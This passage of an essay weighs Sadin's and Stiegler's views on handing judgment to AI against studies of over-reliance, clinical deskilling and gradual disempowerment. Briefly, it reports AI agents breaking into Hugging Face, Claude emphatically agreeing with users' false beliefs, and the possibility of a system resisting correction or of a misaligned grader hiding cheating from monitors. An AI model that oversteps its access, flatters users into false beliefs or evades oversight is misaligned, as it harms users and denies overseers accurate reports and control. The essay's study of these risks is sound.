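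This reply settles who is responsible, but it doesn't reduce the danger. OpenAI chose to run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but presumably nobody there chose the break-in. The people harmed may have chosen nothing, like the buyer who stood outside Robb's building. And if Bostrom is right that a system could one day resist correction, later choices would not matter once it was built, which makes it more important to understand misalignment before choosing to build it.

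Even the people who study misalignment now delegate part of their judgment. AISI used a language model to search other models' records for cheating, because there were too many records for people to read. Its staff tested this monitor against examples they had found themselves, and they still read records by hand before publishing results about what a model can do. METR had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, score the severity of its 44 incidents, 21 of which came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. If researchers stopped checking such scores, a misaligned grader could hide the behaviour they were looking for.

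## What studies show about people handing judgment to AI

Sadin's argument depends on two claims about behaviour, that people act on the output of AI systems and that people who make a habit of this stop judging for themselves. He supports both mostly with examples. Psychologists have since tested the first claim by letting people consult a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and medical researchers have tested the second by measuring how well doctors work when the AI is off.

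### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people in a laboratory seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and argue for the tempting wrong answer to the others.

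People who could use the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The second figure overstates people's obedience, because many people reach the same wrong answers unaided. Participants without a chatbot answered only 45.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy is therefore a better measure of the chatbot's influence. It rose 25 percentage points, to 71.0%, on questions where the chatbot was right and fell 14 points, to 31.5%, where it was wrong. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly raised the average score. But people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the others, and those who faced more wrong advice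 were not noticeably less confident.

People who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often, while those who did well on a short reasoning test followed it less often. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of them a 20-cent bonus for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. PsyPost reports that these participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Few people get such feedback at work, least of all managers choosing between job applicants.

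Sadin counts hesitation and doubt among the traits that make someone free, and a second set of experiments measured something close to them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. The researchers chose details that the AI in the study nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

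In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, so some people must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Even with money at stake, people declined only 7% of the questions, against 39% without AI.

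Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has fair reason to believe its answer about a turtle, and stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered these questions correctly. The experiments show that people fail to notice when a source has become unreliable, which is a smaller fault than giving up judgment altogether. Nobody has yet tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

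### Rejecting good advice

People also reject AI advice they should have taken. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes avoided it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human. They called this "algorithm aversion". Researchers now distinguish over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which it defines as rejecting correct advice.

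In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, participants often rejected correct advice from an AI and often followed wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Using their own judgment made participants less accurate than if they had always followed the AI. They can have been right in at most 64% of trials (the 54.2% in which they followed correct advice plus the 9.7% in which they rejected wrong advice), compared with 75% for the AI.

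The experiment also compared ways of presenting the advice. With one, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The presentation changed how much people trusted the AI but didn't make them better at telling when it was right.

These results fit only part of Sadin's account. He is right that people are poor at assessing what a system tells them, but they don't simply submit to it. Whether they defer too much or too little seems to depend on how the advice reaches them and whether they have seen the system fail. In the experiments on "I don't know", participants saw a fluent answer and never saw it turn out to be wrong, which is probably closer to how most people use a chatbot.

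*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "top-2 assistance", which offers people two candidate answers, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave, by contrast, found a clear loss of accuracy when a chatbot argued for a single wrong answer.

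### What people ask Claude to decide

Laboratory studies often ask people questions they have little personal stake in. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. A Claude model rated this risk in each conversation from "none" to "severe", so researchers did not have to read private messages. The table gives the rates Anthropic published.

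| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude on moral questions |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

The first and last categories resemble Sadin's aletheic and injunctive power. The middle one, deciding what matters, is a step his account leaves out. Handing over actions is the most common problem in its mild and moderate forms, where people let Claude make an occasional decision for them, and the rarest in its severe form, where they let it run their lives.

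The rates also depend on the subject. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. One group of users asked Claude, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, what to say to a romantic interest. Claude gave them exact wording and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent messages Claude drafted regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

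Sharma and colleagues found that when users formed false beliefs, most often the user brought a suspicion or a flattering idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Claude invented the false claim outright much less often. The man with the bad business plan is in the same situation. This pattern suggests that in personal matters chatbots do more harm by flattering people than by revealing supposed truths to them.

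Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, partly because an expression of regret counted as one of those signs. People who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. These ratings are strong evidence for Sadin's claim that people welcome the services that direct them.

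But the study does not measure everything Sadin worries about. It rates the risk to a user's beliefs as "none" when the information is accurate, however blindly the user accepts it, so a chatbot that was always right would pose no such risk by this standard. The rates are also per conversation rather than per person, so someone who talks to Claude every day has many chances to have a bad one. Bad conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

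The researchers' check of their ratings was also lenient. They report that the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "severe" case that the model called "moderate" would count as agreement. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model. In a later post, it acknowledged that companies often analyze their data to answer their own questions, and said it had let three outside institutions run their own studies of its data.

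### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare how the same 19 doctors worked without it before and after its introduction. The doctors were experts with almost 28 years' experience on average.

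In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. If AI caused the drop, about 60 in every 1,000 patients left with an adenoma that the doctors would have found before.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The doctors' workload had also grown, and tired doctors miss things. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. The patients were slightly different too, although the decline remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct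 evidence of lost skill only in this study, and added that the season could have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

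| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

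Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly on a day without it, then go back to searching thoroughly once the marker is gone for good. If so, the doctors kept their skill but used it less, which would count against Sadin's claim that people almost never recover what they give up.

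But the Norwegian result is weaker than it looks. The AI made no difference to the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may have ignored it, in which case it could not have weakened their skills. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. One of them did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better results later on from trainees who had learned with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

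### Thinking at work and writing essays

Evidence about AI's effect on thinking in general is more limited. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft surveyed 319 people about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Many said they spent less effort producing material and more effort checking it and adapting it to the task. The survey relied on what people remembered and believed about their own thinking at one point in time. It can't show whether AI made anyone think less, because people may trust it most with tasks that need little thought.

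An MIT experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), drew far more attention. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

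In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched, so those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker brain connections, which the team described as a "cognitive debt". Critics objected to the small sample and to the analysis of the brain recordings. They also pointed out that the unaided group had practised writing without help three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time in the study, so a lack of practice could explain the difference. Lower brain activity also isn't the same as damage, since using a calculator takes less effort than doing long division.

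The quotation result is more interesting, and it doesn't depend on electrode readings. It suggests that people can hand in a text without ever having had its contents in mind, like the manager who signs a reference without noticing that she disagrees with it. It doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write a text themselves.

Students are a harder case because they haven't yet acquired the ability. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students experience AI, describes two who got stuck and asked the AI for more help without trying to repair their understanding. Some participants felt ashamed of relying on it, and one called it a "gaslighter" because it was so confident when it was wrong. These accounts can't establish how common the pattern is, but they suggest that it sustains itself, because a student who no longer understands the code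 can't judge the AI's next suggestion.

### Better results with AI: the Swedish mammography trial

The strongest study is a trial in which AI helped. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of screening Swedish women for breast cancer. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result.

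Epocrates reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. Radiologists also had fewer images to read, 44% fewer according to interim results.

The percentages are shares of all cancers found either at screening or afterwards, before the next round was due. The later ones, called interval cancers, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So screening with AI found about 1.4 more per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer were found later. Most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused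 harm.

The trial is still a serious problem for Sadin. The women in the AI group did at least as well on every measure, and a radiologist still looked at every image. The radiologists delegated the decision about which images needed a second reading, and the AI made it well. Sadin could correctly reply that the trial did not test whether radiologists still read as well without the AI, but a woman whose cancer the new method finds has little reason to prefer the old one.

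### Explaining a proof on video

The mammography trial let an AI system share the work without testing whether anyone understood its reasons. The computer science conference STOC requires an author of each paper to explain it on video, to try to ensure that people still understand work done with AI help. Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at the major conferences was becoming more frequent.

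The committee's experimental rules for 2027 also let reviewers use AI and limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The two previous editions received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

Under the rules, people can delegate the discovery and keep the judgment, a possibility Sadin usually rejects. An author may learn from the AI why the proof works, as a student learns from a textbook, but must actually learn it. Preparing a talk is a good test of this, because people tend to notice gaps in their understanding when they try to explain a step aloud. The public list also puts the author's reputation at risk, since colleagues can see who vouches for a paper.

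A video is weaker than an examination, though, because nobody can interrupt it with a question and an author could read out a script that the AI wrote. Questioning one author of each paper for 20 minutes would be a better test, but would take 555 hours for 1,665 papers. The rules are evidence of what one profession wants to keep, but the committee has no results yet on whether it can keep it.

### Beyond the length of an experiment

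None of these studies can settle whether Sadin's fears for children are right. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions in one sitting, the Polish study compared two periods of about three months, and even the Norwegian trial followed its less experienced doctors for only about two years. Nearly all the people studied also learned to reason, write or read medical images before chatbots existed. No adult has yet grown up with a chatbot, so nobody knows what happens to someone who never practises a skill unaided.

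Studies of individuals also can't show what happens when everyone uses the same system. Suppose a woman applies to ten companies, each of which has a 20% chance of inviting her to an interview. If their managers judge independently, she has an 89% chance of at least one invitation (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten rely on the same program and it gives them all the same answer, her chance is only 20%. A study of any one company would miss this drop, because that company's own decisions would be no worse than before.

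Experiments can only partly settle whether losing a skill matters when results improve. Sharma and colleagues write that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not lost any power that counts. That seems right about navigation, where people mainly want to arrive, and it probably holds for mammograms too, where patients want an accurate result. It is less convincing for the daughter deciding about her mother's care home, because having thought about it herself is part of what she owes her mother, and experiments can't measure how much that is worth.

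## Sadin and Bernard Stiegler's pharmacology

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies learned their skill with cameras, screens and textbooks, so even what they could do without AI depended on technology. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) thought every human ability, including judgment, depended on technology in this way. Like Sadin, he feared that calculation was displacing judgment, and Sutherland finds the two equally pessimistic about computing. But Stiegler thought people had always judged with technical help, so he looked for technologies that would help them judge better.

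Stiegler discovered philosophy in prison, where he spent five years for armed robbery. He later founded a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris and co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for a public policy on digital technology.

### People and their tools

Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary*, a glossary of Stiegler's terms, describes human beings as born premature and incomplete. They develop only with the help of technical "prostheses", meaning anything artificial that people use to think or act. A child who learns to read and count depends on letters and numerals that other people invented, and may later use them to reach conclusions nobody taught her. In Stiegler's view, people become independent by depending on such prostheses, and they never stop depending on them.

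The most important prosthesis is memory outside the brain. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (Manche, 2021) explains this with a melody, an example Stiegler took from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. To hear a melody as a melody, a listener has to hold on to the notes that have just sounded, which Husserl called primary retention. Remembering the melody the next day is secondary retention. Stiegler added tertiary retention, memory stored in an object such as a score or a recording.

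The three kinds affect one another. Someone who plays a recording twice hears it differently the second time, because the first hearing changed what they notice. Objects also let people inherit memories of things they never lived through, which is how a student can learn geometry from Greeks who died two thousand years ago.

### Poison, remedy and scapegoat

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth invents writing and offers it to Thamous, the king of Egypt, as a remedy for forgetting. Thamous replies that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and repeat things they have not understood. Anne Alombert, a philosopher who continues Stiegler's work, retells the story in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025). She sees a similar risk in ChatGPT, which relieves people of the need to express themselves as well as the need to remember.

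Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a remedy and a poison. Jacques Derrida, who later supervised Stiegler's doctorate, drew attention to the double meaning in 1972, and Stiegler applied it to every technology. He meant that a technology helps and harms by the same means. Writing both relieves memory and weakens it, because nobody has to remember what they can look up. Which effect is stronger depends on how a society adopts the technology, such as whether its schools teach pupils to discuss what they read or only to recite it.

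The word had a third meaning, "scapegoat". According to Ars Industrialis, people who take no care over a technology may look for someone or something to blame for the damage. The association therefore recommends starting with what a technology does for its users. It cites Alcoholics Anonymous, whose treatment begins by acknowledging what drink does for the drinker. Someone treating a man's reliance on chatbots this way would first ask what he gets from them, which might be relief from the fear of saying the wrong thing to a grieving friend.

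### Knowledge that doesn't come back

Stiegler uses the word "proletarians" for people who have lost their knowledge, whereas Karl Marx used it for people who own nothing but their labour. Stiegler developed the idea from Marx's notes on machines, which describe how a worker's skill passes into the machine. For example, someone who tends a power loom may never learn to weave.

Stiegler accepted putting knowledge into objects, since otherwise nobody could pass it on. He objected when people did not learn it back from those objects, which he called "an exteriorization without return". A cook who follows a written recipe eventually knows how to make the dish, but a worker who heats up ready-made meals in a canteen can do it for years without learning to cook.

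In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler restates the history he told in *La Société automatique* (2015). In the nineteenth century, machines took over craftsmen's knowledge of how to work. In the twentieth, television and marketing replaced consumers' knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, algorithms are taking over theoretical knowledge, so the people who design systems and make decisions are now losing knowledge too. Stiegler thought that even Alan Greenspan had suffered this loss. Sadin's history of delegation follows much the same order.

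Stiegler thought every major technology upsets a society's habits before people learn to live with it. In *Dans la disruption* (2016), he argued that companies now exploit this delay by innovating faster than societies can respond, so that they can impose their own models. The essayist Philippe Lemoine similarly says in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Alombert and the digital policy expert Henri Verdier, that writing was almost 3,000 years old when Socrates questioned it. The Greeks' own alphabet was only a few centuries old by then, but they still had far longer to adapt than anyone has had with ChatGPT.

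### What to do with the time

In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, Stiegler said that automation had caused a decline in wage labour. If fewer people earn wages, fewer can buy what the machines produce. But he distinguished employment from work, by which he meant activity that develops a person's knowledge. He hoped automation would free time for such work. For example, if a program took over a nurse's paperwork, she could study why some of her patients recover faster than others.

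To pay for that time, Stiegler wanted to offer everyone a "contributory income", on condition that they used their abilities in a project of value to others. He modelled it on the French scheme that supports performers and film crews between engagements, when many of them rehearse or learn something new. His institute and Ars Industrialis planned a ten-year experiment in Plaine Commune, a district north of Paris.

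Sadin's fable of the nightingales, in which nobody ever learns what the birds do with the time they save, is a good objection to this hope. Stiegler could answer that the birds had no income or institutions to support anything else. Manche objects instead that Stiegler's forecasts of the danger from automation had no economic justification. Paying people to learn may be worthwhile even when jobs are plentiful, so the proposal could be justified without those forecasts, but it would be less urgent.

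### Sadin and Stiegler compared

| Question | Sadin | Stiegler |
|---|---|---|
| What is a human being? | A being with a natural capacity to judge | A being formed by tools and external memory |
| What do people lose? | The exercise of judgment and, since ChatGPT, of speech | Knowledge of how to work, live and theorise |
| Who is responsible? | Technology firms, with the help of governments, employers and users | Firms that outpace society, and governments that leave technology to the market |
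| Could the same system do good? | Seldom, and generative AI should be banned | Often, if people changed its design and learned to live with it |
| What should people do? | Refuse, testify and form collectives | Build other systems, teach people to use them and pay for contributory work |

Sadin and Stiegler do not seem to have debated each other in print, and Sutherland, who discusses both, mentions no such debate. Their arguments still conflict at several points.

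Sadin accounts for responsibility better than Stiegler does, because his idea of technoliberalism at least attributes a motive to companies. Stiegler told an interviewer late in life that he wanted to "put down capitalism, for good", but Manche argues that he blamed the loss of knowledge and neglected profit. For instance, Stiegler traced the Industrial Revolution to James Watt's meeting with the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton, although the supply of cheap labour helped decide whether steam would replace water power. And if Greenspan is as much a proletarian as a warehouse worker, the word no longer distinguishes people who gain from automation from people who lose by it.

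### Was judgment ever free of technique?

In 2013 Sadin lamented that humanity, once free to pursue its own destiny, was giving way to an "organico-synthetic compound". Stiegler thought human beings had always been such a compound. Sadin's description of his own 2018 book gives Stiegler's view some support. He described it as a tool for readers to determine themselves "in the exquisite sensation of touching printed pages" (Sutherland's translation), and a printed book is an industrial product and a form of external memory.

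Sadin could reply that a book leaves its reader to think, while an AI system delivers the conclusion. Stiegler made almost the same distinction when he separated analysis from interpretation. Sadin could therefore give up the claim that judgment is innate and keep most of his argument. He could then also tell harmful tools from harmless ones by asking whether their users end up knowing more. STOC's video rule would pass this test, since an author has to learn the proof that the AI found.

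Stiegler's claim that all judgment needs some technical support has a weakness: his idea of technique covers everything from flints to smartphones. The glossary even lists language among the artificial supports of thought. On that definition, nobody could find a human being without technique, so the claim can't be wrong, but it tells us little about any particular tool. People judged well for thousands of years without writing, and the claim doesn't show that judgment needs any other particular tool or will survive its use.

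Stiegler was also too confident about what machines would never do. He allowed that software might sometimes certify a new idea, as the proof checker Lean now does, but he thought people could never delegate the invention of new categories to it. In June 2026 Alombert still counted a new theorem among the singular events that move a culture forward and that automated prediction threatens to eliminate. Four months later OpenAI released the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which uses a completely new construction. Sadin is also wrong about machine originality, but his argument about judgment doesn't depend on that claim.

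### A drug without a therapy

Followers of Stiegler's pharmacology would complain that Sadin condemns technology without offering a therapy, by which they mean the habits, rules and teaching that make a technology livable. Sutherland quotes a version of this complaint by Daniel Bougnoux, who wrote in 1993 that critics of technology turn it into "a Satan or scapegoat" without studying how people use it. Verdier gives a small example of therapy. He overheard his 20-year-old daughter call a man a real bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT. There was no law about such letters, but she and her friends were already working out when it is wrong to delegate writing one.

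The complaint is only partly fair. Sadin wants schools to teach foundational texts, and his publicly funded collectives resemble Stiegler's contributory income. But these proposals are ways of living without AI. A teacher whose pupils all have a chatbot at home also needs to know what homework to set, and Sadin's advice to refuse AI doesn't help her much.

Sadin would answer that some technologies cannot be made beneficial, and that a society has to be able to forbid things. He wrote in 2016 that no individual or collective life is viable without prohibitions. The two sides partly agree here, because Ars Industrialis accepts that a technology may be too toxic for any society to adopt safely, and says that nuclear power raises this question. A pharmacologist can support a ban, but only after asking what the technology could do under other conditions.

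### Cover for systems built to replace people

Sadin could object in turn that a company selling software to replace translators can agree that every technology is both poison and remedy, promise to limit the poison, and carry on. Lemoine came close to this view when he told Alombert that a pharmakon heals or harms depending on the dose, and that everything is a question of proportion. By that reasoning, the software would harm translators only if it were used too much.

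Alombert rejected this view. She said that whether a system is a poison or a remedy depends on what developers build it to do as well as on how people use it. Her example was a tool she had helped to develop, which transcribes videos and finds the moment when a speaker says a given word, so that a researcher can go to the material directly. The same kind of technology can power a chatbot that answers without giving its sources, so that the researcher doesn't have to look at the material at all.

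She also called the industrial and economic model behind today's generative AI "intrinsically toxic", which is nearly as harsh as anything in Sadin's work. She would replace it with small, specialised models for tasks that people have decided together to automate. She would stop chatbots from saying "I", because the word encourages users to confide in them as if they were people. She would also make AI companies pay into a fund for human creators and contributory platforms, and require social networks to allow recommendation systems designed by others.

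Alombert explains better than Sadin why predicted language could become uniform. She points out that people who accept a suggested word help make the prediction come true, whereas a weather forecast doesn't cause the storm it predicts.

*Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025) collects twenty contributions meant to avoid both "blind fascination" with AI and "irrational rejection" of it. Sadin fits neither description, because he rejects generative AI but gives reasons. Some of the chapters would suit him. Jean Lassègue's title links delegation to machines with the dispossession of the self, and Félix Tréguer's describes AI as speeding up capitalist and bureaucratic domination.

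Whether pharmacology shields companies from criticism depends on whether it can identify a poison in advance. Stiegler's measure was negentropy, roughly a system's capacity to produce order and diversity instead of becoming uniform. But he admitted that what looks like decline from one angle can look like renewal from another, so a company could always choose the more favorable view. Alombert's questions about who owns a system, how it makes money and what it does for its users are easier to apply. Still, a charity could run a free chatbot that writes condolence letters, and its users would delegate just as much to it as ChatGPT's users do. Only the question about what the system does would reveal that, and it is the closest to Sadin's.

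### Tournesol: judgment returned, or a better source of advice?

Alombert's best example of a poison turned into a remedy is Tournesol, a platform that recommends YouTube videos. YouTube's own system relies largely on what people watch, while Tournesol asks its users to choose two videos and say which one they would recommend more widely, on a scale that runs from 10 points for one to 10 points for the other. They can also compare the videos on particular qualities, such as reliability. *Tournesol* (2021), an early paper on the project, explains that the platform does not ask for ratings out of ten because people use such scales differently. A mathematics video with exacting viewers could score lower for reliability than a worse video with easygoing ones.

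*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes how the platform has turned comparisons into recommendations since September 2023. The platform first gives each user a trust score, because anyone could open a thousand fake accounts. People with an email address from an organisation such as the World Health Organization get a score of 1. They can vouch for others, who receive part of that trust. If someone with a score of 1 vouches for one newcomer, the newcomer gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If they vouch for five people, each gets 0.8 × 1/10, or 0.08.

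Trust then determines votes. Suppose 10 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust publicly compare the same video with others. The platform allows the untrusted group at most 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total, or 3 votes, so each untrusted user gets 0.03 of a vote. If there were only two untrusted users, each would have a full vote. Private comparisons count half as much as public ones.

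The software also uses each user's comparisons to score the videos. A gap of 1 between two videos corresponds to an average preference of about 3 points out of 10, and a gap of 3 to about 7. Since some people compare only excellent videos and others only bad ones, the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1 set a common scale. The software then combines the scores in a way that favours videos on which users agree.

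The people who make the comparisons do regain some judgment, because they have to ask which video deserves a wider audience, a question nobody has to consider when clicking on the next suggestion. Their answers are deliberate statements, unlike the clicks and viewing times that other systems use to estimate what people want.

Someone who only watches, by contrast, receives a list of videos from a system, as she would on YouTube, and in Sadin's terms this is still incitement. The advice comes from a better source, which may make her less inclined to question it. But she can join in if she disagrees with the ranking.

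Alombert describes Tournesol as letting citizens vote for the videos they consider useful to the public, but the votes have different weights. A retired gardener with an ordinary email address may have 0.03 of a vote, even on a video about roses, while an official at the World Health Organization has a full vote. The platform needs some defence against fake accounts, and its designers have published the rules, so people can argue about them, which YouTube's users can't do with its rules. But someone still had to choose the weights, and most viewers will never know them.

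Drawing on Arendt, Sadin could also object that contributors to Tournesol never have to persuade one another. If one user finds a video dangerous and another finds it essential, each enters a number, and the software combines the two without either user learning the other's reasons. Wikipedia, Alombert's other main example, does better in this respect because its editors have to argue about an article until they can agree on the text. Most readers never look at those arguments, but anyone who doubts an article can read them and take part.

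## Losing influence without a hostile machine: structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Tournesol gives its users more say over one recommendation system. Some researchers on AI risk ask whether people could lose their say over whole economies and governments, even if nobody tried to take it and every AI system did what its owner asked. Their question is closer to Sadin's concerns than the misalignment argument is, but they disagree with him about why this would happen and what people would lose.

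### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, researchers usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any accident or malicious user.

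Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, tightly interlocked timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A government that fears AI will help a rival find its hidden missiles has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

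Incentives can also cause what looks like a plain accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

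Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. In the small example of Claire's loan, a braver clerk would have changed the result for her, but the bank's quota on exceptions would still have led to the next refusal. For the same reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for rules that bind all competitors at once. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rival countries can agree on such rules.

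The Uber crash was still an accident, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges this, and notes that a category limited to cases where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Asking how structural causes contributed to any given harm is more useful than treating structural harms as a separate class.

### Why institutions have served people

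In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues hypothesize that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces their participation.

They first explain why these institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. The other is that the institutions need people's work, attention and consent. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second reason because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

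In a rich country, for example, almost anyone can buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century.

States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Wanting educated workers and willing soldiers has given governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

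Culture's dependence on people limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. A sect that ruined all its members would eventually have no one left to spread its beliefs.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to other work. The argument's most important premise is that AI will be different because it will do nearly all cognitive work better or more cheaply than people. If a large share of work still requires people, they will keep much of their bargaining power.

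### How each institution drifts

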